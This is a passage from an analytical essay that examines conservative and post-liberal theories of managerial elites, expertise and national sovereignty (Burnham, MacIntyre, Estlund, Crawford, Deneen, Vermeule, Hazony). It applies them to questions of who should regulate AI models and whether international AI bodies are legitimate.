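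Lyons treats AI as an instrument that will make detailed control easy, and he thinks managers who can shut a person out with one click will do so. He gives the example of an American whom Amazon locked out of his "smart home" after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from his doorbell. A reader who accepts this argument has as much reason to fear AI in the hands of a company as in the hands of a government.

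Auron MacIntyre, a commentator at the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argues in *The Total State* (2024) that the American constitution didn't prevent the rise of this ruling class because separated powers check each other only if the people who hold them want different things. If one class staffs the courts, agencies, universities, newsrooms and big companies, the checks exist only on paper. He combines the ideas of Burnham and Francis with those of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and Nazi party member from whom the phrase "total state" comes. Burnham's remedy for any ruling class was strong rival elites, and MacIntyre is in effect claiming that America no longer has them. The Supreme Court's decision to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes is evidence against that claim.

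### The "new class" and the "professional-managerial class"

The Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas wrote *The New Class* (1957) about Communist officials, and according to Byrne he borrowed from both Burnham and Trotsky. In the 1970s Irving Kristol and other neoconservatives (former liberals who had moved right, mainly over social policy and the Cold War) applied the phrase to American teachers, journalists, social workers, foundation staff and public-sector lawyers, who in their view disliked business and gained from government programmes. Chronicles treats the new class as another name for the managerial elite, but the two theories differ on corporate executives. Kristol saw executives as victims of the new class and told them to stop giving money to universities that were hostile to them, while Francis counted them as members of the class.

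On the left, Barbara and John Ehrenreich coined "professional-managerial class" in 1977 for salaried mental workers who own no means of production and whose main job is to keep capitalist society going. The class includes engineers, managers, teachers and nurses. The Ehrenreichs estimated that it made up between a fifth and a quarter of Americans, and thought it stood between capital and labour, at odds with both. It has power over workers but doesn't rule, and it is too large to be the small governing minority that Burnham had learned about from Mosca.

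The difference shows when each theory has to place the same three people.

| | Hired head of a car factory | Government toxicologist who only advises | Founder who controls his company's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Member | Outside, a skilled worker | Capitalist who also manages |
| Kristol | Outside | Member | Outside |
| The Ehrenreichs | Member | Member | Outside, a capitalist |
| Francis | Member | Member | Hard to place |

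Someone who switches from one of these theories to another mid-argument can therefore change who is guilty without seeming to. Founders matter most for AI, because they still run several of the largest AI companies, but the theory that modern conservatives use most is the least useful for understanding founders.

### Does the theory still describe a class?

Burnham's control test sorts people without considering their opinions. Francis's larger class makes that difficult, because people whose jobs place them in it disagree about politics. For example, the hired head of an oil company who gives money to Republicans and wants a smaller Environmental Protection Agency would belong to the class by occupation. A writer who leaves her out is sorting by opinion, which makes it true by definition that the class has a progressive ideology.

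Alma Cohen and three co-authors examined the political donations of the chief executives of about 1,500 large listed American companies from 2000 to 2017, and classed roughly 58 per cent of them as Republicans and 19 per cent as Democrats. The federal civil service leans the other way. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records to voter registration and found that about half of the staff were Democrats, well ahead of the Republicans, and that the lean was stronger at senior levels. These findings support Burnham's 1959 claim about how officials vote, but they count against the claim that state and corporation share one ideology, at least at the top of the corporation.

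A defender of the theory can argue that power lies with managers below the top. The businessman Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate in 2024, argues that such managers control what companies like Disney and Google make, and that most of them are liberal. The head of the oil company may likewise work with people who disagree with her. This is a fair point, and one test of it is who gives way when the two levels conflict. Walmart, Meta and Target all cut back their diversity programmes between November 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to power, and their staff did not stop them.

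Some writers would say that the managers were only adapting to survive. A 2025 columnist in Chronicles found it hard to tell whether Trump and his technology allies were getting the managerial system "kneecapped—or upgraded". Lyons is less careful about the Farage case. An outcry forced the bank to apologise and some of its senior people out of their jobs, and Lyons calls this an exception to the rule. If closing the account proves that the regime rules, and the bank's humiliation doesn't count against that claim, it isn't clear what evidence would.

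Haywood raises a better objection, though he intends it as a friendly amendment. He points out that China has plenty of managers but no equivalent of American progressive ideology, and he concludes that the ideology of America's rulers is "happenstance". But if managers in Beijing and Washington do the same job and hold opposite views, then the job does not produce the views, and the last step of Francis's argument fails. Managers would still share an interest in more administration, but that is a weaker claim, and it has known exceptions. The economist Alfred Kahn took over the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares, in 1977 and used the post to campaign for deregulation. Congress passed it the next year, and the board closed in 1985. It would take many such cases to refute a general tendency.

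Many on the right also now seem to use the word "regime" for whatever they dislike. Ford (2026) lists other names for the enemy, including "gynocracy" and "soy globalism". He also quotes the activist Christopher Rufo, who wants conservatives to recapture institutions by replacing their leaders. Burnham would have expected the new leaders to behave like their predecessors. If new leaders with better opinions would fix an institution, then the problem was the old leaders' opinions, and the theory of a managerial class adds nothing.

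### What Andreessen and Vance took from it

Among people with influence over AI, Marc Andreessen draws most clearly on Burnham. He co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds AI companies and campaigns on AI policy. When Cowen (2024) asked him in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* which social thinker helped him make sense of current trends, he answered, "my favorite is James Burnham." He contrasted the "bourgeois" capitalism of founders like Henry Ford with the "managerial" capitalism of today's public companies, which executives and fund managers control. He said such managers may be necessary because the organisations are too big for one person, but they seldom invent anything, which leads to stagnation. In his view, start-ups should bring back some bourgeois capitalism to "poke and prod everybody into action".

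The first half of this is Burnham's argument with small changes. Burnham thought managers were ending capitalism, while Andreessen thinks they run a dull version of it. The second half is Andreessen's own, since Burnham saw no way for the owner-founder to regain control. Andreessen had already used the idea before 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to explain why venture capital exists.

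Andreessen's attack on experts has sources other than Burnham. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. It also names as an enemy the "credentialed expert worldview", which it calls unelected, unaccountable and "playing God with everyone else's lives". Burnham is one of its more than fifty "patron saints", a varied list that also includes Pareto, Andy Warhol and Ada Lovelace. In the text itself, Andreessen credits the economist Thomas Sowell for his distrust of expertise and Friedrich Hayek for his distrust of central planning, both from the free-market tradition. The record shows that Andreessen uses Burnham to explain why big companies stagnate, but not that Burnham is why he opposes AI regulation. In the conversation with Cowen, he criticised President Biden's AI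 order, which he said had let some fifteen agencies into the field in undefined ways, but he did so some time before Burnham came up and didn't connect the two.

J. D. Vance, who as vice president told a Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, is harder to place. *The mind of J.D. Vance* (Fea, 2024) sets out seven influences on him that the journalist Ian Ward named in July 2024, including Patrick Deneen, the investor Peter Thiel and the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Burnham, Francis, Gottfried and Lasch are not among them, and Vance doesn't seem to have credited any of the four in public. According to Ward's interview on Democracy Now!, Vance has said that he belongs to the post-liberal right and sees his role in Congress as "anti-regime".

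If Burnham's ideas reached Vance, they most likely did so through Yarvin, who has long recommended Burnham to his readers. In a 2021 podcast, Vance mentioned Yarvin while arguing that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". Vance may therefore have absorbed some of the theory at second hand, but that is an inference from what his friends read.

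Other accounts of Vance's intellectual ancestry rely on resemblance. In The Nation (2024), the writer John Ganz traces Vance's speech to the 2024 Republican convention to the tradition of Buchanan and Francis. The columnist David Brooks, whom Voegeli quotes, thinks Lasch said almost all of it first. Jacobin's *J. D. Vance Is Summoning the John Birch Society* (2024) finds in Vance the economic programme of a far-right anticommunist group of the 1970s. These accounts can't all have found the source, and perhaps none has, because any speech that sets ordinary people against an elite will resemble earlier speeches that did the same.

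Lasch's influence on Steve Bannon is better documented. Voegeli recalls a 2017 Axios report that Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, named *The Revolt of the Elites* as one of his favourite books. Eight years later Bannon worked against the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, while Andreessen's firm supported it. Andreessen had learned from Burnham to see founders as the managers' rivals. Lasch's elite are people who have cut themselves off from the country that made them rich, and for Bannon that describes a technology founder at least as well as a civil servant.

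## Post-liberal writers on expertise and the common good

Burnham and his successors described how managers gain power and whom they serve. That doesn't settle whether managers have a right to govern, since a selfish official may still hold his office rightfully. The post-liberals address that question more directly, drawing on philosophers who don't share their politics. Nearly all of these writers hold that expertise alone gives no one authority over others. They disagree about whether experts should have power on other grounds, and the post-liberal Adrian Vermeule wants them to have a great deal of it.

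### MacIntyre on what managers claim to know

The fullest attack on the expert's claim to authority comes from the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), who is not the Blaze commentator Auron MacIntyre. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) tried to explain why modern moral disputes never end. He also criticized managers, among whom he included civil servants as well as company executives.

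In MacIntyre's account, managers claim to be neutral about ends. Ministers or shareholders choose the goal, and managers offer only skill in reaching it, so their claim to obedience depends on their being effective. To steer people and institutions effectively, they have to be able to predict the results of their actions, which takes generalisations that work like the laws of physics. Social scientists have found none, so MacIntyre concludes that the knowledge that would justify managers' authority does not exist. He argues that "managerial effectiveness" is a fiction officials use to pass off their own preferences as findings.

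MacIntyre applies a strict standard for what counts as a law. Chemists know that the gas laws hold for all gases except at very low temperatures and very high pressures, and they can specify those limits. He contrasts this with some respectable findings in social science, such as Oscar Newman's finding that crime in tall buildings rises with their height up to thirteen floors and then levels off, or James Davies's that revolutions break out when a period of rising expectations ends in a setback. The historian Walter Laqueur cited the Russian and Chinese revolutions as counterexamples to Davies's claim, but social scientists kept using it without being able to say exactly where it held or what it implied for cases not yet observed.

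MacIntyre argues that economists have a poor record of prediction. He says none of them foresaw stagflation, the mixture of stagnation and inflation that hit rich countries in the 1970s. He also cites a 1975 comparison in which sophisticated forecasts for the OECD countries did worse than simply assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years.

MacIntyre thinks this failure is permanent, for four reasons. First, nobody can predict a radically new idea, because describing it means already having it. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's example of a Stone Age man who forecasts the invention of the wheel and invents it by explaining what a wheel is. Second, people can't predict their own decisions before they make them, and because an official's future decisions will affect what everyone else does, he can't fully predict the others either. Third, people in conflict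 hide their intentions and often play several games at once, as when a union leader negotiating pay hopes for a job with the employer. Fourth, there are plain accidents, such as Napoleon's cold at Waterloo.

One of MacIntyre's examples is a computer simulation of the Vietnam War built by two American researchers. It relied on official figures, which the military was falsifying, and the Tet offensive of early 1968 proved its predictions wrong. When the researchers published their work that year, they proposed adding the causes of Tet to future studies. MacIntyre replies that a war has no fixed list of causes that a modeller could complete in advance. He points out that someone playing the Confederates in a board game of Gettysburg can beat the Union because, unlike Robert E. Lee, the player knows which battle he is in.

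These reasons vary in strength. Popper's applies to inventions such as the wheel, but not to next year's burglary rate. MacIntyre also argues from mathematical logic that nobody could write a program to forecast which theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He is wrong about this, because although Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every formula, whether a proof exists, a program doesn't need that ability to forecast that a few particular formulas will soon be proved. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2024) rejects three other arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, partly by comparing them with what social scientists now do. MacIntyre admits that he has no proof and says only that he cannot make sense of the idea that some genius might overcome the obstacles. He also grants that a great deal is predictable, including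 daily schedules and many statistical regularities, though one of his examples, that suicides rise sharply at Christmas, is a myth.

MacIntyre's weakest premise is that officials need law-like generalizations about society to justify their authority. An insurer can set a sensible premium without a law of burglary, and most officials would say that their claims are just as modest. MacIntyre anticipates this reply and accepts the modest claims, but says they could never justify the amount of power that bureaucracies hold. So the dispute is over how much knowledge a given amount of power requires, and he doesn't say how to measure that. A fairer test is whether the official predicts better than whoever would otherwise decide. The OECD forecasters failed this test because they predicted no better than a rule of thumb. But the test applies equally to voters and to a company that forecasts the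 effects of its own product. If nobody can predict society, that removes one reason to let officials decide, but it gives no reason to prefer anyone else.

The argument also fits badly with the theory of a managerial class. Lyons fears managers who can control everything at the click of a button, but MacIntyre thinks that company presidents can't even control their own companies, and that an organisation that tried to make everything predictable would become too rigid to succeed. "No one is or could be in charge," he writes. He still thinks officials do harm, though mostly not the harm they intended. Someone who quotes both writers against AI regulators has to choose whether to object that an agency would control too much or that it would only pretend to have control.

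In a prologue to the 2007 edition of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre denied any sympathy with contemporary conservatism. He called it a mirror image of the liberalism it opposes, because it is committed to a corrosive free market and uses the state for its own coercive purposes. He described the conservative moralist as a stock character of modern life, alongside the corporate manager, and acknowledged a lasting debt to Marx. His view of managers later softened. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* describes his praise for administrators at the early BBC, who gave programme-makers the space and resources to pursue ends they had made their own.

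The right took up the argument without these views. The conservative political theorist Nathan Pinkoski applied it to public-health experts during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Coronavirus and the Cult of Expertise*, published in First Things. He added that experts tend to treat the aim of their own work as the highest good, so economists put utility first and public-health specialists put preventing death first. People who study catastrophic risk from AI may well have the same habit.

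### Measuring a model and forecasting its misuse

MacIntyre exempts genuine specialists, such as biochemists who study insulin, so his argument doesn't apply to everything an AI regulator would do. To find that a model gives an amateur real help in making a nerve agent, the panel of scientists might ask untrained volunteers to plan the synthesis, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine, and then mark the plans. This is a measurement of one model on one task, and another laboratory can repeat it. It can still mislead, because someone with a good written plan may be unable to make the nerve agent, and because the testers may not have tried hard enough to get the model to help. But these are ordinary errors that more testing can reduce.

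But the panel forbids a release because of what it expects people to do with the model, not because of a score, and that expectation is a forecast about society. The scientists have to estimate how many people will try to make the agent, whether they will get the ingredients, whether the police will notice, and whether a foreign company will release an equally helpful model next month. All four of MacIntyre's obstacles apply here. Poisoners hide their plans. Someone may think of a use that no tester imagined. Companies will react to the panel's ruling, which the panel hasn't yet decided. And the result may depend on an accident, such as an amateur dropping a flask.

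Some kinds of misuse are easier to forecast than others. Fraud is common enough that analysts can follow the monthly totals, notice when a new model changes them and correct their estimates. MacIntyre accepts this sort of statistical regularity. Chemical attacks by amateurs are so rare that analysts have almost no record to correct their estimates against, yet these attacks are among the cases for which people most want a panel.

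This argument doesn't show that the panel should allow the model's release. The company that wants to release it is also making a forecast, that the harm will be small, and has no better science of society to base it on. The argument does give a reason to divide the work differently. Congress could decide in advance that no company may release a model that gives amateurs a certain amount of help with nerve agents, and leave the panel only to measure whether a model does. People whom voters can remove would then make the guess about society, and the scientists would do what MacIntyre admits they can do. This is harder when Congress has not anticipated the danger.

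MacIntyre also imagined computers that exchange information, compete, cooperate and choose between courses of action. He argued that although engineers could explain every movement in such a machine electronically, its behaviour would still be open to all four kinds of unpredictability. If so, forecasting what thousands of AI agents will do among people and one another is more like forecasting a society than testing a chemical, and a laboratory test of a single agent establishes less than the word "measurement" suggests.

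### Estlund's question

David Estlund, a democratic theorist who draws on the liberal philosopher John Rawls, argues that even excellent forecasts would not by themselves confer authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones. But he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that getting from "I know what should be done" to "I may make you do it" takes a further premise, and he calls omitting that premise the expert/boss fallacy.

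An argument that experts should rule because they know best needs a further premise, and the obvious one is that whoever knows best may rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tested this premise by putting Catholics in the place of economists. If the premise holds and Catholicism is true, Catholics may impose their laws on everybody, and an atheist can object only that Catholicism is false. Few people accept this, and the argument is no better for economists. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise gives authority only if it is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones but excluding crazy or vicious ones. He thinks no claim that one group of citizens knows better than the rest would pass this test. Even if researchers control for class, race and religion, people could reasonably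 suspect that the educated share some other bias that nobody has thought of yet.

Estlund thinks knowledge still matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with a coin toss. His model is the jury. A jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent still may not free him if a proper trial convicted him. The verdict binds even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. Jurors are unelected, as the AI panel's members are, so the analogy partly supports the panel. If Congress sets up the panel by statute, and the panel hears the company's side and publishes its reasoning, its orders might bind as a verdict does, whether or not everyone accepts that the chemists know best.

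Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics, replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He found "because I know best" a better answer than "because there are more of us", provided it is true. But Estlund's point is that the people who have to obey usually can't tell whether it is true. Caplan's other charge, that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy, is harder to answer. Some reasonable people reject majority rule, and Caplan wanted less of it. If their objection counts as much as an atheist's, democracy fails the test as well.

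In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without Estlund's test. He asks, much as Joseph Raz would, whether citizens do better by obeying experts. They do better only if recognising the right expert is easier than judging the question themselves. In a divided country, different citizens have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert has authority over everyone. This argument applies well to AI, because researchers disagree in public about how dangerous it is, and someone who can't assess the models is hardly better placed to assess the researchers.

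### Crawford on decisions that nobody can explain

In *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* (American Affairs, 2019), Matthew Crawford, a writer with a doctorate in political theory, uses the judge as his model for how people in power should justify their decisions. A judge writes an opinion defending the decision on the basis of law, precedent and common sense. Free people can accept the decision as legitimate because they can examine the reasons and argue with them. But the people who build a machine-learning system often can't explain how it reached a particular result. Crawford concludes that decisions made this way cannot win rational assent, however accurate they are, and that those who rely on them are asking for the kind of trust that people once gave to priests.

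Crawford compares algorithmic governance with the administrative state. He borrows the law professor Philip Hamburger's idea that rulers always want to "exert more power with less effort". They want to avoid the effort of persuading people, which an agency can skip when it makes a rule that Congress would have had to debate. Algorithms save still more effort. They particularly suit managers, because nobody in a company has to answer for decisions it buys from an outside supplier's software. Crawford leaves open whether Hamburger is right that administrative power lies outside the law, and notes that Vermeule says it doesn't.

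Crawford thinks technocrats also misunderstand disagreement. He quotes Barack Obama telling Google's staff in 2007 that Americans have good instincts but are misinformed, and that a president can "give them good information". Someone who believes this doesn't argue with his opponents, because he sees their dissent as a failure to process the facts. Crawford, who voted for Obama in 2008, saw Trump's appeal partly as a reaction to this attitude. The same attitude is common in debates about AI. A specialist who assumes that opponents of licensing haven't read the research has no reply to one who has read it and objects to who would hold the licence.

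Crawford's argument supports less of the conservative case than it seems to. He concedes that people also invent reasons after the fact, so a written opinion is valuable because it gives others something to challenge. American law already requires agencies to publish most proposed rules, take comments and explain the result, and courts strike down rules that an agency can't justify. By Crawford's test, an agency that forbids a model and says why is more legitimate than a company whose model refuses someone a loan for reasons that nobody knows. The test would count against an AI regulator mainly where its evidence is secret. Some of it would have to be, because a full report on how a model helps to make a nerve agent would help someone make one.

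### Deneen's better elite

Patrick Deneen, a political scientist at Notre Dame, argues in *Regime Change* (2023) that expert managers rule against the interests of those they claim to help. He starts from the ancient idea that every society divides into the few and the many. Aristotle and his successors hoped to mix the two in one constitution so that neither could ruin the other. Liberals, in Deneen's account, believed that progress would make the division harmless, with market liberals counting on economic growth and progressives on social liberation. Both expected ordinary people to resist, so both kept control in the hands of an enlightened elite. Deneen argues that the progress that followed weakened the family, the neighbourhood and the church, which had protected ordinary people from the ambitious.

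Deneen wants to replace the elite with "a better set of elites", in a line quoted by The Lamp, rather than abolish it. New Oxford Review's *Meet the New Elites, Same as the Old Elites* traces his criticism of the elite largely to Burnham, and he shares Burnham's view that some minority will always govern. Institutions could keep their present form under different people with a different ethos. A few members of the ruling class would have to change sides, and fear of an organised populace would keep the new rulers honest. Deneen calls this using "Machiavellian means to achieve Aristotelian ends". His practical proposals, according to Liberal Currents' *Patrick Deneen Fails to Understand the Liberal Tradition*, include a larger Congress and seats for wage-workers on the board of the Federal Reserve.

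The Federal Reserve proposal would be easy to adapt to AI. It keeps the expert body but changes who sits on it, so an AI licensing board might include nurses, truck drivers and call-centre workers as well as computer scientists. That would partly answer the complaint that chemists are no better than their neighbours at judging how much danger a country should accept, but not the objection that the public can't dismiss the board.

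Critics doubt that better people would be enough. A left-wing essay in The Point compares Deneen's plan to the end of the film *Metropolis*, where the rich learn compassion and the workers go back to the machines. The essay also describes an objection from a fellow post-liberal, Sohrab Ahmari, a Catholic journalist who defines class by ownership of productive assets. He rejects "pseudo-Burnhamite theories of class" that put college-educated employees in charge of the economy, and points out that a devoutly Catholic private equity partner will still do what the market rewards. If he is right, a more virtuous head of an AI company would change little while companies still competed for customers, but a binding rule on every company might change a good deal. Ahmari's version of post-liberalism therefore leads more directly to regulation than Deneen's.

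Deneen also assumes that the many want stability and continuity. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books objects, from the right, that there are two popular classes rather than one. Either way, Deneen's test could support or oppose AI rules, depending on what most working people want. If they want strict rules on chatbots, an official who writes them serves the many, and an investor who denounces him as a technocrat belongs to the few.

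### Vermeule's defence of strong agencies

Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule spent much of his career defending the bureaucracy that other conservatives want to dismantle. According to a hostile essay in the London Review of Books, he long argued that judges and legislators should defer to regulators because only regulators have the expertise for complex problems. After he became a Catholic in 2016, he also wrote about what the bureaucracy's power is for. In *Beyond Originalism* (Vermeule, 2020), he urged conservatives to stop relying on the original meaning of the Constitution and argued that "strong rule in the interest of attaining the common good is entirely legitimate".

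Vermeule argues that government exists to secure the common good, which he identifies with peace, justice and abundance. In his view, any regime that pursues it is legitimate, and mass elections are only one possible way of keeping rulers informed. He thinks modern problems are too complicated for courts and legislatures to handle in detail, so expert agencies should act and the other branches should mostly let them. The uses of state power he defends include vaccine mandates and environmental protection. In a 2015 article quoted by the London Review of Books, he argued that a government careful enough to avoid every abuse would act too seldom, too slowly and with too little skill, so the best amount of abuse is greater than zero. Someone who applies that reasoning to AI would accept a regulator that sometimes blocks a harmless model.

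Vermeule's critics on the right focus on his trust in officials. A reviewer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a libertarian-leaning law blog, says he gives no reason to believe that agencies would adopt his version of the common good, even if it is correct. *Recovering Classical Legal Constitutionalism*, by scholars who share his classical principles, criticizes his theory of constitutional law for leaving out the Constitution. Walayat, in *Vermeule's Society and Its Enemies*, is more sympathetic and thinks critics have mistaken Vermeule for an advocate of activist judges, when his project concerns the purposes of the whole political community. But a project that broad makes it more important to know who runs the agencies.

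Estlund's Catholic example applies closely to Vermeule. If a true account of the good were enough for a right to rule, a non-Catholic could object to a Catholic administrator only on the ground that the doctrine was false. Vermeule can reply that every government acts on some view of the good, and that liberals who claim neutrality only hide theirs. But he still sides with the experts on legitimacy. Like a defender of an AI safety agency, he says that a body may give orders because it is competent and aims at the right things, though the two disagree about what the right things are.

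If an agency staffed by psychologists banned romantic companion chatbots because it judged that they make young people less likely to marry, Vermeule could welcome the ban on his own principles. Crawford would ask whether the agency had explained itself to people who disagree, and Deneen would ask whether its staff had any loyalty to the families they were protecting. A reader of MacIntyre would doubt that psychologists can forecast marriage rates. Post-liberals can therefore agree that companion chatbots are bad and still disagree about whether experts should ban them.

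Vermeule has sided with the Trump administration against the lower courts and has urged conservatives to use the bureaucracy for their own aims, as Obama and Biden did for theirs. But, as the London Review of Books points out, the administration has been cutting the federal workforce on which his theory relies, by as many as 300,000 people in 2025.

### Subsidiarity

A middle position comes from Catholic social teaching. In the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), Pope Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that it is unjust for a larger and higher body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The principle also obliges the higher body to help when a family, a town or a trade union can't cope alone. Expertise matters here only as part of the capacity to do a particular job. A national agency may know more about child development than a mother does, but it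 should not take over raising her child if she can do it herself.

Subsidiarity would spread decisions about AI widely. Parents and teachers would decide whether a school uses an AI tutor, and doctors would decide whether to rely on a diagnostic program. The national government would test whether models can help make nerve agents, because towns lack the laboratories and the harm would spread beyond any one town. A supporter of subsidiarity can thus accept an expert agency for weapons tests but oppose it if it begins to approve classroom software. Neither MacIntyre's suspicion of managers nor Vermeule's confidence in them leads to that distinction.

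The difficulty with subsidiarity is that, in practice, the larger body usually decides whether a smaller one has failed. The European Union wrote the principle into its treaties in the 1990s, and since 2009 national parliaments have been able to make the European Commission reconsider a draft law that they think breaches it. In the first fifteen years they gathered enough objections only three times. The Commission withdrew one of those drafts, but denied that it had breached the principle. Vermeule's discussion of subsidiarity stresses the higher authority's duty to step in when lower ones fail, which does not reduce the power of a strong state.

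Subsidiarity also requires that the smaller bodies exist. Crawford recalls Alexis de Tocqueville's admiration for Americans of the 1830s, whose children made the rules for their own games and punished those who broke them. Americans later ran their unions, lodges and fire companies in much the same spirit, but salaried professionals now run most such associations. If a parish or a union can no longer judge an AI system for its members, then under subsidiarity the decision moves to a higher body. A dangerous model that one country forbids can reach its citizens from another, so on the pope's reasoning the competent body for some AI risks might be international.

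## National conservatives on sovereignty and international bodies

National conservatives usually deny that an international body could be the right one to deal with any AI risk. They hold that the nation is the largest community that can govern itself, so no international body has the right to overrule it, however competent or well-meaning that body is.

The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony, who chairs the foundation behind the national conservative conferences, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Virtue of Nationalism* (Hazony, 2025), the updated edition of his 2018 book. *The book that launched a new conservative movement* (2025), a review in the Washington Examiner, credits the book with a deep influence on Vice President Vance. The review gives no evidence for this, but Vance has spoken at the conferences.

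### Hazony's argument from loyalty

Hazony uses "nationalism" in an unusual sense, to mean the view that the world does best when nations chart their own course without interference. He uses "imperialism" to mean the attempt to bring peace and prosperity by uniting mankind, as far as possible, under one political regime. A country that conquers its neighbours out of national pride is therefore imperialist in his terms. This lets him deny that nationalism caused the Second World War, since Hitler wanted an empire, but the denial depends mostly on his definition.

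In *The Liberty of Nations* (Hazony, 2018), an essay adapted from the book, Hazony asks why people pay taxes and serve in the army even when the party they voted against is in power. He explains this by mutual loyalty. In his view, the losers of an election obey the winners because the winners are still their own people. People come to treat their family as part of themselves, and then their clan, their tribe and their nation. Hazony thinks that states which last are more like families, whose members stand by each other through bad years, than like firms, whose partners keep asking whether the deal still pays.

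Hazony argues that this loyalty has an upper limit. A sympathetic reviewer for Mere Orthodoxy explains that people form such bonds by struggling together against outside threats and rivals, which mankind as a whole does not have. In an earlier essay, *On the National State, Part 1* (Hazony, 2002), Hazony argued that a nation, like a family, can exist only as one among others. The Rothschilds, for example, could not adopt everybody and still be the Rothschilds. An empire has no such internal limit and can keep growing.

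Hazony concludes that a body which gives orders to nations must rely on coercion, because it lacks the loyalty that makes people obey willingly. He thinks this holds whether the body seems "vicious or benign". Because it claims to act for humanity, it can always set aside the complaint of any particular people. He therefore counts the United Nations, the European Union and the World Trade Organization as imperial projects, though states joined all three voluntarily.

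The last step of the argument is the weakest. As the Mere Orthodoxy reviewer notes, Hazony asks what holds a political community together, rather than Locke's question of what makes a government legitimate. An answer to Hazony's question could give us reason to expect a world government to be feeble or oppressive, but it can't show that such a government would have no right to rule. Locke's premise about consent would support that conclusion, but Hazony rejects the social contract. He needs something like the premise that laws rightly bind people only when they come from a community those people regard as their own.

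The loyalty a political institution needs depends partly on what it asks of people. A state that conscripts soldiers may ask them to die for it, so it needs far more loyalty than the World Trade Organization, which needs trade ministries to change a tariff occasionally.

Hazony's evidence is that no multinational empire has ever been a democracy, and that the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Syria and Iraq held together only by force. Yet he lists India, whose constitution recognises twenty-two languages, among the successful national states. He can reply that a shared past made Indians one nation. But if a successful union counts as proof that its members were already a nation, no case could refute the claim that only nations can sustain democracy.

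The sovereignty objection differs from the objection to rule by experts, though people often make both. *Empire of Liberalism*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, links Hazony's argument to the fear of "transnational technocrats" who would regulate every part of life. But an elected world parliament with no experts in it would still fail Hazony's test, because its voters would not be one people. A national AI licensing board staffed entirely by scientists would pass it, though critics of rule by experts would still object.

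### What the 2022 Statement of Principles allows

National conservatives put both objections into one document in 2022. *National Conservatism*, a statement of ten principles by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues, recommends "a drastic reduction in the scope of the administrative state" at home. Hazony and N. S. Lyons were among its nine drafters, and its signers included Peter Thiel, Christopher Rufo and Russ Vought, who later became President Trump's budget director.

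On foreign affairs, the drafters are more permissive than Hazony's definitions suggest. They accept military alliances, trade agreements and other joint work, provided that each member keeps its independence. But they "oppose transferring the authority of elected governments to transnational or supranational bodies". (A supranational body is one that can overrule its member states.) They argue that such transfers weaken representative government, make the public distrustful and increase the influence of autocracies. They also condemn Chinese and Russian imperialism alongside the "liberal imperialism" of the West. *Mending Walls* (DeMuth, 2019) had already summarised Hazony's account of liberal imperialism, in which Western elites since 1945 have come to prefer it to national self-determination.

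International arrangements differ widely in how much authority they take from a government, so it helps to rank them by that measure.

| Arrangement | What a member state accepts | Example | Does it fit the Statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | It shares findings and may ignore what it receives. | Weather services pool their observations. | Yes |
| Non-binding declaration | It makes a political promise without legal force. | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Yes |
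| Treaty with exit | It takes on duties it has read, and can leave after giving notice. | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 | Yes |
| Inspection | It lets foreigners check whether it keeps those duties. | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Probably |
| Delegated rule-making | A body writes new rules, often with a chance to opt out. | The International Health Regulations | Only if opting out is easy |
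| Binding majority decision | New rules bind even the members that voted against them. | Most European Union law | No |

The drafters draw the line between inspection and delegated rule-making. In the rows of the table above that line, a government has agreed to every duty it owes, while in the rows below it, someone else can create new duties. The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 and the UN's scientific panel on AI belong in the first two rows.

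Delegated rule-making is the hardest case to judge, because a state can be bound by a rule it never actively accepted. Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the latest set in July 2025, so its government kept the final decision, but a government that missed the deadline through inattention would have been bound.

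Hazony's own position is stricter, at least in theory. A critic in Comment's *Why Do the Nations Rage* quotes his demand that readers choose between an international regime that "imposes its will on subject nations" and nations that are free to set their own course. A reviewer in RealClearBooks' *Nationalism May Have Virtues, but Can It Work* (2018) complains that this choice leaves no room even to ask what the right balance between national and international power would be. Even a friendly reviewer in Mosaic's *How to Defend Nationalism, and How Not to* (2018) faults this "ironclad dichotomy". The Statement is more useful for judging a real proposal because it leaves room for cooperation between the two extremes.

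### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to make or keep chemical weapons. An organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to the plants that members declare. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the visit. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

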